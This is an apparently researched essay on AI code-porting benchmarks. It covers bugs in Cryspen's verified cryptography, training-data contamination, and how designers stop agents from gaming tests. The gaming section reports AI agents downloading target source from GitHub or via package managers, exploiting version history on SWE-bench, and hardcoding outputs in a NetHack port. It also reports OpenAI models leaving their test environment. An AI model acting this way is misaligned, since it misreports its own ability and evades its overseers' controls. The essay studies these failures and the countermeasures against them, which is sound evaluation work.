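In early February 2026 the auditing firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Cryspen co-founder Bhargavan, who had also worked on HACL*, replied on 12 February that verified libraries can still have bugs, but that nobody had yet found one in libcrux's verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses another name for Cryspen, reported three errors in the ML-KEM specifications and proofs.

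One was a rounding mistake. To save space, ML-KEM compresses some numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits. To decompress a value y, a program computes 3329y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, it rounds by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. The specification always added 1,664, which is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, the values 0 and 1 should decompress to 0 and 1,665, but the specification gave 832 and 2,496. Symbolic Software's claim that the results differ on every input is slightly overstated, since both formulas decompress 0 to 0 when d = 11.

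Another error was in the specification of encryption, which left out a step that reverses the NTT. It therefore added a polynomial in transformed form to others in ordinary form, and the result was meaningless.

The remaining error was a false lemma, a supporting statement in a proof. According to the lemma, a function that reads 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in a single bit. F* would have rejected this if it had checked the proof, but Cryspen's build system skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, while the documentation listed the code as fully verified.

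The Rust code for decompression and encryption was correct, and Symbolic Software reported no fault in the function that reads 12-bit numbers, so these errors didn't endanger users directly. Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means only the code that runs. But the build system had also skipped the proofs that were supposed to connect this code to the faulty specifications, so Cryspen claimed more in its documentation than it had proved.

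Running every proof from scratch, as the graders for s2n-bignum-bench and lf-lean do, would have exposed the false lemma. It would probably have exposed the wrong specifications too, because the correct Rust code didn't match them. But if the code had contained the same errors as the specifications, the proofs could have passed, and only an independent check would have helped, such as Microsoft's practice of running the specification on official test vectors.

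Later that month, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reported a more dangerous kind of specification error in code for the signature scheme ML-DSA. Cryspen had written rules for how certain Intel instructions behave, and its proofs assumed these rules were correct, but one for multiplication was wrong. A false assumption can let a checker accept proofs of false statements, even when it checks every step.

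*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's fullest account of its findings, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Four were in specifications and proofs, and nine were in code that Cryspen had never verified. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal, and another could make a program reuse a nonce.

The faults in rustls-libcrux, which connects libcrux to a Rust library for TLS, were also outside the verified code. Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS*, published in March, reports that rustls-libcrux rejected about 75% of valid signatures made with ECDSA P-256, a common signature scheme. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers. The standard encoding adds a zero byte before a number whose first bit is 1, so that programs don't read it as negative, but rustls-libcrux accepted only numbers of exactly 32 bytes. Each number has an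 even chance of needing the extra byte, so only a quarter of signatures have none.

Rustls-libcrux also discarded the authentication tag when it encrypted messages for TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. The receiving program requires a tag, so the connection would fail.

Ordinary tests would have found both faults almost immediately. The chance that ten valid signatures would all pass is about one in a million. A benchmark that graded only a library's verified core would have missed both faults, no matter how strong the proofs were.

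The same post criticises Bertie, Cryspen's own implementation of TLS 1.3. Researchers had used formal methods to study the security of its opening exchange of messages. But Bertie didn't check that a server's certificate came from a trusted authority or matched the site's name, so an attacker could pose as any website. A valid proof about the exchange can still omit these essential certificate checks.

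Bhargavan's reply came before the March findings, but it describes the same pattern. In his experience, bugs turn up in wrappers and platform-specific code, not in large verified components. He acknowledges that HACL*'s developers found errors in its specifications twice in nine years. He adds that libcrux is still a pre-release library and that Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled code runs in constant time. He says people still need to review and test verified libraries.

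The two sides also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes, later applied them without credit, and called its disclosures irresponsible. Bhargavan later told The Register "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi. Symbolic Software also has a stake in the dispute because it has released a competitor to hpke-rs, described in its *hpke-ng*. But the code and specifications are public, so anyone can check the technical findings.

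Kobeissi found the same types of gaps in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. The two projects managed those gaps very differently, including in whether they ran the proofs automatically and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

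## When the model has already seen the answer

Language models learn to program largely from public code, and almost all the target programs in these benchmarks are open source. A model may have read the original program, or somebody else's port of it, long before an agent starts on the task. Researchers call this exposure contamination. It can raise a score without making the model any better at rebuilding software it has never seen. How much it helps depends on what the model saw:

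- If the model saw the original source, a black-box task can turn into a port from memory. The same memory adds little to an ordinary port, because the agent has the source in front of it anyway.
- If the model saw an existing port in the requested language, it may know a finished answer. That helps with both kinds of task.
- Published standards and test vectors give a model the algorithm and some correct outputs, often with sample code, as in Eastlake and Hansen's document.
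- The benchmark's own tasks become training material once its developers release them. Epoch AI has published 22 of MirrorCode's 25 targets, which make 132 tasks across six languages. Okhravi and colleagues have put both TRACTOR batteries and all three milestone projects on GitHub. Anyone can post solutions to these tasks, and later models may train on them.

Many programs are exposed in only some of these ways. Gotree's source is public, for example, but no standards body has specified what its 40-odd commands should do. Well-known cryptographic software is exposed in all four ways. Cryptographers publish their algorithms so that others can look for weaknesses, and two programs can exchange protected data only if they implement the same algorithm exactly. Standards bodies therefore publish precise specifications with test vectors, and programmers have written the common algorithms in almost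 every language. Benchmark designers are drawn to cryptographic software because so many correct answers are available.

Memorised test vectors do the least damage, because held-out tests use new messages. Memorised code is harder to guard against.

In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues try to rule out recall by telling agents to rebuild each program from its observed behaviour, even if they recognise it. The grader can't enforce this instruction, and for some features no one could follow it. The compression program xz, one of the targets, can store a SHA-256 digest in a file so that users can detect damage. Its manual names the hash function without explaining it, so an agent that doesn't take SHA-256 from a library has to recall the algorithm.

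A model is much less likely to recite a whole program than a single function. A model that recalls each token correctly with probability 99.99% would reproduce a 300-token function perfectly 97% of the time. For gotree's 16,000 lines, at roughly ten tokens a line, the chance of a perfect copy would be about one in 9 million. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls one such pattern "exponentially fast decoherence" and finds that the length of the solution and the randomness of the model's word choice affect how much memorisation shows. It also finds that further training on worked examples improves the scores of lightly contaminated models but lowers those of heavily contaminated ones. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for contamination by subtracting a fixed amount from a score.

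But a coding agent doesn't need perfect recall. It can write a rough version from memory, compare its behavior with the original program's, and fix the differences. A program's length therefore protects a benchmark against memorization less than this arithmetic suggests.

### Rust versions of SPHINCS+ before TRACTOR

Several public Rust packages offered SPHINCS+ before the TRACTOR teams began work in June 2025. One, pqcrypto-sphincsplus, only wraps C code, so a model could learn little from it about writing the algorithm in Rust. But in August 2024, when NIST published the final standard under the name SLH-DSA, Trail of Bits released a version written entirely in Rust and contributed it to RustCrypto, a widely used collection of cryptographic packages. Another pure Rust package, fips205, dates from the same year. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Momeu's agent, came out in November 2025, so its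 training data could have included all of these packages.

None of them would pass TRACTOR's tests unchanged, because they use SHA-2 and SHAKE instead of BLAKE. NIST also changed some details when it standardised the scheme. For instance, SLH-DSA normally adds a short prefix to a message before signing it, unlike SPHINCS+. A model that reproduced a memorised port would get every signature wrong.

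The model could still reuse most of the design, because the hash function is usually a separate component and the code for the chains and trees around it stays much the same. In a port, the C source already shows that design, so what the model remembers mostly helps it express the design in Rust, such as how to handle arrays whose size depends on a build setting or how to switch between hash functions.

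Momeu's agent reproduced the wrong input length that Momeu's team had put into the C test program. No public Rust version would contain that mistake, so the agent clearly didn't just copy a port from memory. This is good evidence that it followed the code it was given, at least for hashing, but it doesn't show how much easier the work was for a model that had probably read two other Rust versions.

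### MirrorCode's memorisation screen

Contamination matters more for MirrorCode, because the agent is not supposed to know the source at all. Epoch AI acknowledges that models have probably seen the original programs in training. It screened the targets for memorisation, and some passed while others showed evidence of it. Its summary of the benchmark refers readers to the paper for details.

A common way to screen for memorization is to show a model the beginning of a source file and measure how closely its continuation matches the real one. This comparison can miss a program the model has memorized, because the model may reproduce a function's logic, including its hard-coded values, with different variable names and layout.

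Models rebuilt several programs that had passed the screen, and they failed on programs that showed signs of memorisation. From this, Epoch AI infers that memorisation didn't dominate the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation contributed. It also expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to a codebase that no model has seen.

The successes show that a model doesn't need memory of the kind the screen detects. The failures show that such memory isn't enough. Both findings are useful, since they rule out the simplest explanation, that agents solve exactly the programs they can recite. But they are compatible with almost any amount of help from memory. Take an imaginary benchmark of 20 programs, half of which passed a screen:

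| | Solved, of 10 memorised programs | Solved, of 10 that passed the screen | Overall solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makes no difference | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Memory triples the solve rate | 9 | 3 | 60% |

In both rows, the model solves some programs that passed the screen and fails on some that it had memorised, so Epoch AI would have made the same two observations in either case. But on new software, a model like the one in the lower row would score 30%, half its score on the benchmark.

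Even the full counts would need careful interpretation, because the two groups of programs probably differ in other ways. Models are more likely to memorise popular programs, which may be small, classic utilities or huge modern tools. Size might explain the high solve rate if the memorised programs are mostly small, or could hide a real benefit from memory if they are mostly large. Ruff is very widely used and was still among the programs on which agents did worst, so familiarity evidently doesn't make up for every difficulty.

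It is reasonable to expect these abilities to carry over to unseen code, and the screen can support the claim that agents would still solve some programs. It doesn't test how much worse they would do, so the drop could be anywhere from nothing to very large.

A model may also be familiar with the kind of code a target contains. The reader of Epoch AI's launch notice who called most of the targets collections of standard functions adds that the training data contains "droves of examples" of such functions. A model could know many ways to parse a data file without having seen a particular target's parser. No test for memory of the target would detect this, and it's hard to call it contamination, because programmers would call the same knowledge experience. But it limits what we can infer from a high score about a model's ability to write software that does something new.

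### Go and Ada

The choice of language gives some evidence about whether a model is recalling a public version of the program in that language. Epoch AI's leaderboard pairs a mainstream language with one that has little public code. With two exceptions, the pair is Go and Ada, a language used mostly in aviation, defence and other safety-critical systems. Many common utilities have a public Go version, but far fewer have one in Ada.

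If agents relied mainly on recalling finished ports, they should do much worse in Ada, where there are few ports to recall. A small gap between the languages would therefore be evidence against that explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether agents remember the original source. A model that remembers how a C program divides up its work, which data structures it uses and how it handles unusual inputs can apply that knowledge in either language, which would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged.

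The pairing of program and target language affects how directly an agent can use remembered source. Gotree was originally written in Go, so an agent asked for a Go version could reuse the source from memory, while an agent asked for an Ada version would have to translate it.

MINT Research's *Model Capabilities and Open-Model Markets* (2026) reports scores of 64% for Claude Fable 5 and 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Epoch AI posted in the summer. These are probably leaderboard scores, since the older GPT-5.5 had reached 44% in the launch evaluation, which included the small programs. Fable 5 was the first tested model to solve the C preprocessor and pkl in at least one run, so Opus 4.7's celebrated version of pkl must have fallen short of a perfect score.

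Fable 5's overall score of 64% sets a minimum for its score in the rarer languages. The leaderboard counts mainstream and rarer languages equally, with 45 attempts in each group. Even if Fable 5 had succeeded in every mainstream attempt, it would have needed to solve 28% of the others to average 64%. So at least that share of its work in the rarer languages was perfect, and ready-made ports can't easily explain it. Based on the overall score alone, the gap between the groups could be anything from zero to 72 points. A gap of a few points would mean little in either direction, because a single attempt changes a group's score by 2.2 points.

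A large gap would also be ambiguous. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) note in *Agnostics* that models excel at Python and JavaScript but do poorly in languages with little training data. An agent could fail in Ada because it has no port to recall or because it makes more mistakes in Ada.

Go's standard library includes RSA, AES and the common hash functions, while the Ada standard has no cryptographic routines, so an agent rebuilding mailauth has to write more code in Ada. A lower Ada score on a cryptographic program like this could be due entirely to the several hundred extra lines of difficult code rather than memory.

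### What the remedies cost

Benchmark designers can reduce contamination mainly by using private targets, rare languages or altered source code. Each addresses only some kinds of exposure.

Keeping MirrorCode's three private targets secret protects them from people posting solutions. But Epoch AI describes MirrorCode's tasks in general as reimplementing open-source programs. If the private targets are also open source, models may have been trained on their code, even though the choice of programs is secret. Two of the three are in the leaderboard and account for 12 of its 90 attempts. With so few attempts on just two programs, even a large difference between private and public scores could come from the difficulty of the programs.

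A stricter method is to use code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses private production code licensed from companies and asks agents to make the kinds of changes those companies' engineers would make, such as fixing billing or calculating taxes. It tests maintenance rather than porting, but it illustrates the drawbacks of keeping code private. It has only ten tasks, and each combination of model and agent software attempts each task eight times. The leading combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded 38.8% of the time. One unusually easy or hard task can change such a score by up to ten percentage points, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks to check whether the tests are fair.

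Testing on private code is also less useful for cryptography than for billing software, because a company's private AES code still has to implement the public AES standard to decrypt anyone else's data. Although the model won't have seen that company's code, it will have seen hundreds of programs that do the same thing. Private cryptographic designs would avoid this problem, but experts distrust them for good reason, and a test built on them would be weak evidence of how well a model handles the software people want to port.

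Asking for a port to a rare language takes evaluators less work, because they can keep the same target and tests. It removes most finished ports from what the model could have seen, but not the original source or the standards. The score then depends partly on skill in a language that few users may want, so a result in Ada is only indirect evidence for someone deciding whether to move a C library to Rust. The protection may also fade, because as AI makes ports cheaper, people will publish more of them in unusual languages and future models will train on them.

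Evaluators can alter the source program so that a remembered answer is wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize or Generalize?*, tested this idea on short coding problems, making variants by mutation, paraphrasing and rewriting the code. They report that models given a variant often produced something close to the memorised solution to the original. The models they tested are now old, and short problems are easier to memorise than whole programs, but the experiment shows how altered tasks can expose recall.

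The effect is easy to see in hash functions. One step of SHA-256 rotates a word by 7 places and by 18. If an evaluator changed the 18 to a 19 in the C source, an agent that read the code would copy the 19, while an agent that relied on memory would write 18 and get every digest wrong. TRACTOR's use of BLAKE in SPHINCS+ works similarly, but at the scale of a whole component.

After the change, the published test vectors no longer apply, as with TRACTOR's BLAKE build, and neither do collections such as Wycheproof, so the evaluators may break something without noticing. A model that "corrects" the 19 to an 18 also fails the test, although that habit could be valuable in practice, where an unexpected constant in a standard hash function is usually a mistake.

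Altering the constants also works only for ports. In a black-box task, the evaluators would have to state the new constant in the documentation, or the task would be impossible. For a program whose behaviour is visible from a few runs, such as a column selector, the evaluators could change how it treats empty columns and expect a careful agent to discover the change.

### When recall is part of the skill

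There is a good case for not trying to remove the effect of memory. An engineer who rebuilds an email authentication library already knows how DKIM signatures work, and employers pay for that knowledge. Cryptographers also advise programmers to follow known designs rather than invent their own. A test that penalised a model for recognising RSA would measure something that no sensible project needs. A model given only a black-box version of a cryptographic program needs recall to rebuild it.

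This argument holds best when the score is used to estimate how well agents can rebuild other famous open-source software. If a team wants a new version of a common compression tool, the model will have seen that tool too, so a contaminated benchmark resembles the real job.

Projects such as the one IFP proposes would translate widely used C libraries into Rust. A model will usually know the C source of those libraries, but it is less likely to have seen a good Rust version, because if one existed there would be much less reason to pay for another. A test score is therefore still a fair guide to this work if the model benefited from remembering the original, but too optimistic if it benefited from remembering a finished port. Scores on SPHINCS+ may overstate how well a model would translate a library of the same size that nobody has yet ported.

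The argument is weakest for private code. DARPA hopes TRACTOR's methods will eventually translate the Defense Department's old software, much of which has never been public. Its documentation may be incomplete, and the people who understood it may have retired. The same goes for a company's decades-old payment system. Recall of well-known designs would help with the standard parts, such as a hash function, but not with the rules that exist only in that system. The argument also doesn't help anyone who wants to use MirrorCode to judge whether AI can plan a large new program, because part of the plan may come from the original program's developers.

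An agent that fills a gap from memory may also reproduce a known fault, such as a leaky tag comparison like AWS-LC's or the default starting value from aes-js, even if the program it is rebuilding never had that fault. Public code includes old versions with such faults, and copies of a faulty version can outnumber the corrected ones. Human experts run the same risk to a lesser degree.

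## Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that remembers a target program's source may not have broken any rule. Gaming means earning a passing score without doing the task that the score is meant to measure, and either the model or the people who submit it can be responsible. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, calls it reward hacking when a model exploits a loophole by itself, and cheating when a submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information.

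OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and the company apologised publicly after the developers removed the agent from the leaderboard. QuantFlow's agent uploaded each task's tests during setup, which the company described as an accident. ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself a file of instructions. In several attempts it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, so the developers changed those scores to zero. Submitters now have to provide a full record of every passing attempt, and an AI judge checks these records for signs of reward hacking.

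In porting and reimplementation benchmarks, a model might store the answers to visible tests, pass the work to the original program or an existing library, fetch the source code, or interfere with the grader. Benchmark developers have published a countermeasure for each.

### Stored answers

If an agent could see every test, it could write a program that looks up each input in a table and prints the stored answer. Benchmarks usually guard against this by holding out some of the tests, as MirrorCode does, or all of them, as TRACTOR and ProgramBench do.

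Suppose a MirrorCode target has 1,000 tests and holds out 34% of them, the benchmark's average. The agent can see the other 660, so a lookup table of their answers can pass those at most. It fails the 340 held-out tests, and the task counts as unsolved.

A score based on the share of tests passed would be easier to inflate. A program that combined the full table with real code that passed half of the held-out tests would score 660 + 170 = 830 tests, or 83%. The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring about MirrorCode's near misses, which usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Even a program that stored every visible answer would have to pass 240 of the 340 held-out tests, or 71%, to reach 900 out of 1,000. A program that reached 90% must therefore have handled most of the test inputs the agent had never seen.

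A difference between visible and held-out test scores doesn't prove that an agent stored answers. The interpreters that Reboot ported passed every visible test but only 75% of the held-out ones, and incomplete code is enough to explain that difference.

### Borrowed programs and borrowed source

In a black-box task, the agent could submit a wrapper, a short script that passes each request to the agent's copy of the original program and returns that program's answer. Yang and colleagues occasionally saw this in early trials of ProgramBench and now delete copies of the original program before running the tests. Epoch AI grades MirrorCode programs in an environment without the original, so a wrapper has nothing to call.

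An agent could also use an existing library instead of writing the code itself. ProgramBench's instructions forbid installing the target program from a package manager and presenting it as new work. MirrorCode's ban on internet access rules out third-party packages. Whether using a library counts as gaming depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Calling a well-tested RSA library is a sound engineering decision, but it doesn't show that the engineer could implement RSA.

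Fetching the original source turns a black-box task into a port or a simple copy. In an early ProgramBench trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project the program came from and downloaded its code from GitHub, so it only had to write a script to compile it. Source code can also be left on the machine. Yang and colleagues first prepared each task by building the program and then having a model delete the source, but the model often missed caches and build files, which agents later found. They now build the program in one container and copy only the executable into another. They also set its permissions so that the agent can run but not read it, and they erase the project's version history.

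Some models had earlier exploited version history on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes. They moved the project to a later version in which its developers had fixed the bug, then submitted the difference as their own work. The benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole in October 2025. Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of solutions in the 20 most recent submissions had used it.

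### ProgramBench with the internet switched on

Yang and colleagues also measured how often models fetch source code. They gave four models unrestricted internet access, told them not to cheat, and had nine AI judges read the record of each attempt. The judges were three copies each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attempt counted as cheating if at least five judges found that the agent had looked up the source or submitted a wrapper.

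By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. For the first three models, 79% to 95% of violations were source lookups. Some agents copied the project from GitHub, while others got the source by installing the project through a package manager. In the main evaluation, GPT-5 mini averaged only 15 calls per task, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6, so its low rate may reflect less activity overall rather than better compliance with the rules.

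The judges disagreed on between 40% and 57% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models. If any vote short of unanimity counts as disagreement, even accurate judges would disagree often. Nine judges who are each right 95% of the time, and who err independently, would all be right on only 63% of tasks. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 across all the attempts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually call that moderate agreement.

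Some of the disagreement was about what the rule forbids, and more judges wouldn't have resolved it. While rebuilding a Rust program called handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source of several other libraries that happened to be on the machine. Five judges called this cheating, and four called it legitimate because none of the files belonged to handlr. The four seem to have the better case, since ProgramBench's published instructions forbid looking for the source of the target program and don't mention the libraries it uses. On another task, Sonnet 4.6 read the target's public documentation online, which five judges called legitimate and four called cheating. The 36% therefore depends partly on what the judges counted as cheating, although copying a whole project from GitHub clearly qualifies.

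Yang and colleagues concluded that they should block internet access entirely. They had first listed forbidden behaviour in the instructions, but the more capable models found workarounds that the list didn't cover. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang says that the internet has legitimate uses, such as consulting a language specification, but that he wants any improvement on ProgramBench to be beyond doubt. A ban has a drawback for security software, since MirrorCode's similar ban kept agents from looking up the email standards that mailauth implements.

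Yang and colleagues still list the forbidden shortcuts in the instructions and threaten to post offenders' records on "an online wall of shame". They keep this text mainly so that agents don't waste time on shortcuts that the technical barriers already block.

### Protecting the grader

An agent that can change the tests, or the program that counts the passes, can pass without writing anything useful. The published countermeasure is to grade the work in an environment the agent has never had access to. MirrorCode also uses a separate grading environment. Epoch AI's grader compares logged outputs, so the agent's program can affect the result only through the text it prints, and no judge has to decide whether that text is good enough.

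*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for 186 tasks in which an agent builds a whole project from a written specification, without access to an original program. Six of the tasks involve security or cryptography. The grader copies the agent's code into a fresh container without network access, runs the agent's installation script and then runs hidden tests. Using a fresh container prevents a program from passing only because of a file or setting left over from the development session. It also catches honest mistakes, such as a program that works only on the machine where the agent wrote it.

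Ding and colleagues also looked for unfair tests. An AI judge examined the failures in 744 attempts and attributed them at least partly to the task in 29 attempts (3.9%). Without the disputed failures, 16 attempts would have passed. Because the audit examines only failures, it can find correct programs that the grader rejected but not gamed programs that the grader accepted. Terminal-Bench's judge reads the passing attempts instead, so it can't find correct programs that the grader rejected.

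### The MirrorCode cheating trial

Epoch AI describes MirrorCode as "cheat-resistant by design." To test this, it told agents to get a high score by bypassing the normal evaluation, and none succeeded against the current version of the software that runs the benchmark.

Telling agents to cheat tests the barriers better than searching ordinary attempts for signs of cheating. In an ordinary attempt, an agent may leave a loophole unused because it never looked for one or because it followed the rules, whereas an agent told to cheat has a reason to look. The trial shows that the barriers held against deliberate attempts to cheat by the models Epoch AI used.

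A trial like Epoch AI's can't show that no loophole exists. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to the models tested, and a stronger one might find a route that they missed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had left their test environment and obtained the evaluation's solutions from outside it (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*). Such a trial is worth repeating whenever a much more capable model arrives.

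The trial also doesn't measure how often agents try to cheat when nobody has asked them to. ProgramBench's experiment gives better evidence of this, although it used different models and allowed internet access. Neither isolation nor held-out tests can stop an agent from using source code it memorised in training.

### What ProgramBench Vetted changed

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks in the style of ProgramBench. Vetto says it audited the original tasks, found problems with duplicated tests, the quality of the task environment, opportunities for gaming, and fairness, and designed its own process to prevent them. Vetto sells evaluation work, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with a free benchmark, but readers can partly check its claims against the ProgramBench paper.

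The complaint about duplicated tests is plausible. Yang and colleagues describe filters that remove weak tests and tests with unstable results, but those filters wouldn't remove a good test that duplicates another. Duplicates distort the average share of tests passed. If 100 of a program's 770 tests repeat one easy check, an agent that gets it right earns 13% of the score. Yang and colleagues warn that this share doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works. Duplicates don't affect the number of programs fully solved, because a program that passes one copy of a test will pass them all.

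Vetto has five AI models write tests in up to 15 separate runs per program, then merges overlapping tests. It keeps two of the original safeguards, which require that the original program pass every test and that a dummy fail every one.

The paper also supports the concern about environments, at least for early versions. Yang and colleagues describe the leftover caches and build files in detail, but they say separate containers ended the problem. Vetto adds AI judges that search each environment for leaks and other agents that repair them, with people making the final decisions. These extra checks could catch mistakes in individual tasks, but they don't by themselves contradict the paper's account of the final design.

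Vetto checks for gaming with agents that try to exploit each task or its scoring, much as Epoch AI did. ProgramBench's published defences block exploits that agents used in trial runs, so a deliberate attack is a useful addition. The two sides come closest to agreeing on fairness. Yang and colleagues found no test that used an undocumented option, and Vetto accepts that documentation omits some of a program's behaviour, which the agent has to discover by experiment.

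Comparing scores on the two benchmarks can't show how much the original flaws mattered. Vetto built its own set of tasks, so a model's scores might differ simply because the programs are easier or harder. Running the same submissions against both the original tests and a corrected version would be a cleaner comparison.

### A game port that matched the screen

The defences so far deal with agents that get answers from somewhere they shouldn't. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a port of NetHack, a dungeon game with about 443,000 lines of code, mostly in C. The agent used only material it was allowed to access, yet its port reproduced the recorded output without implementing the logic that produced it. Although NetHack is not security software, a port of any program could pass its tests this way.

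The port was an entry in a public contest to move NetHack to JavaScript. The contest uses 88 recorded games, half of them public and half secret. Each recording fixes the sequence of keys, and after every key the port has to draw the same screen as the original, for about 22,000 screens in total. The grader also tracks the program's calls for random numbers to check that the game's dice rolls are the same.

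In one public game, a knight's pony bites a kobold zombie and destroys it. Bau compared how two AI-written ports, Xeophon and Lockwo, produce this event. Both draw the right screens. Lockwo's code rolls the damage, subtracts it from the zombie's hit points (its remaining health) and removes the zombie when they reach zero. The pony then grows stronger from the kill.

Xeophon's code checks whether the attacker is specifically a saddled pony. It rolls the dice and ignores the results, prints the message that the zombie is destroyed and deletes the zombie. In Bau's words, "The dice are rolled for their count, not their consequences." The values that the screen doesn't show reveal the difference:

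| After the bite | Original game | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points, current and maximum | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Zombie's hit points when removed | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

There is no sign that anyone told Xeophon's agent to cheat. An agent that keeps fixing the next mismatched screen can produce code like this gradually, one patch at a time. The result resembles a table of stored answers spread through about 130,000 lines of ordinary-looking code, where a reviewer would have trouble finding them.

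A test that replays a fixed recording checks one path through a program. It shows that the port gives the right output for the recorded keystrokes and dice rolls, but not that it would if the pony missed or a dog attacked instead. Counting random-number calls was a sensible attempt to check more than what appears on the screen, but Xeophon's code passed that check too by making the right number of calls.

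The secret games revealed the problem. Xeophon's score was nearly perfect on the public games but much lower on the secret ones. Lockwo scored lower than Xeophon on the public games, but dropped much less on the secret ones. The contest adds the two scores together, so Xeophon still led the category for AI agents in mid-July and Lockwo was fourth. A ranking based only on the secret games would have given no credit for matching the published recordings.

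Even the secret games can miss errors that don't appear on the screen. In one of them, Xeophon put a monster three squares from its correct position, and the error didn't show for sixty keystrokes because the monster was in the dark. Lockwo tracked the monster correctly because its developer, Owen Lockwood, had given his agent a stricter target. He modified the original game to record hidden values, such as each monster's position and hit points, after every keystroke. His port recorded the same values, and a comparison tool showed the agent the first difference.

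This kind of shallow port is unlikely to pass tests of code that signs messages with SPHINCS+, but code that verifies signatures is more like the game, because its yes-or-no answer can be right even if the calculation behind it is missing. TRACTOR's library tests, which compare the state after each call, partly resemble Lockwood's method.

Comparing hidden values works best for ports, where the old and new programs can keep corresponding variables. A correct black-box reimplementation may organise its data completely differently, so its internal values may have no counterparts in the original. Even in a port, the comparison covers only the values someone chose to record.

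## What happens when AI ports are put to use

A benchmark ends before users run a program for years, send it inputs that nobody thought to test and expect someone to fix it when it breaks. At least two AI-assisted ports went into real products in 2026, so there is now some evidence about what happens after a port passes its tests, though most of it comes from the people who made the ports.

### Google's Rust version of giflib

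Giflib, a C library for reading and writing GIF images, is security-critical because the images it decodes may come from anyone. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite the library in Rust, and a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), gives the figures. Giflib has about 3,000 lines of C, as many as the largest of the 80 TRACTOR projects that Arvinte and Cornelius translated. Current models can usually translate programs of that size.

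Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite the C code in Rust. They kept the library's function names so that existing C programs could switch to the new version. Gemini's first attempt needed human corrections, especially at the boundary between Rust and C. A C library can return a pointer to an image with only a comment to indicate who should free the memory. Rust's compiler needs that information in the code, and it can't check what a C caller does with the pointer.

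The engineers then ran both versions on the same files, and Gemini repaired the Rust version over many rounds. The two versions decoded more than 30 million real GIFs to identical pixels. If those files are representative of the GIFs Google receives, fewer than one in 10 million should decode differently, at 95% confidence. That bound is a little too low if Gemini had already used some of the same files to repair the port, although the library is too small to store the correct output for 30 million images.

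Real files seldom contain what an attacker would send, so Google also used differential fuzzing. A fuzzer typically changes some bytes in a sample file and runs the program on the result. If the changed file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes. A differential fuzzer runs both versions on each file and flags any difference in their results. Google's fuzzer ran for 200 million rounds over six days. If its files had been independent random samples, that many rounds would have had a 95% chance of hitting a fault that affects one file in 67 million.

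The fuzzer exposed two faults in the original C code. Giflib's decoder for LZW, GIF's compression method, mishandled an unusual case. The other fault, which an earlier patch had introduced, let the library write outside its allotted memory. An outside researcher later also reported this second fault, and it became CVE-2026-26740. By then Google's production systems were using the Rust version, so the fault didn't affect them.

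As with Wallach's greeting program, the original can be the one at fault, so someone has to examine each mismatch.

The Rust version runs about as fast as the C version. Google was confident enough in it to remove the sandbox around image decoding, which had limited what an attacker could reach after taking over the decoder. Removing the sandbox shortened the slowest response times, but it also made Google more reliant on Rust's guarantees. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found memory-safety bugs in Rust's own core and standard libraries. Programs with no unsafe code of their own could trigger some of these bugs. There is no sign that they affect the GIF library, but a sandbox would limit the damage from a bug of this kind.

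Google has released its AI translation of giflib to Rust as giflib-rs, a reference example for other automated translations. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight. Giflib was also an unusually convenient target because it is small and each image has one correct decoding. Google could also test the translation on millions of real files, and few maintainers of old C libraries have a similar collection.

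### Half a million lines of Bun

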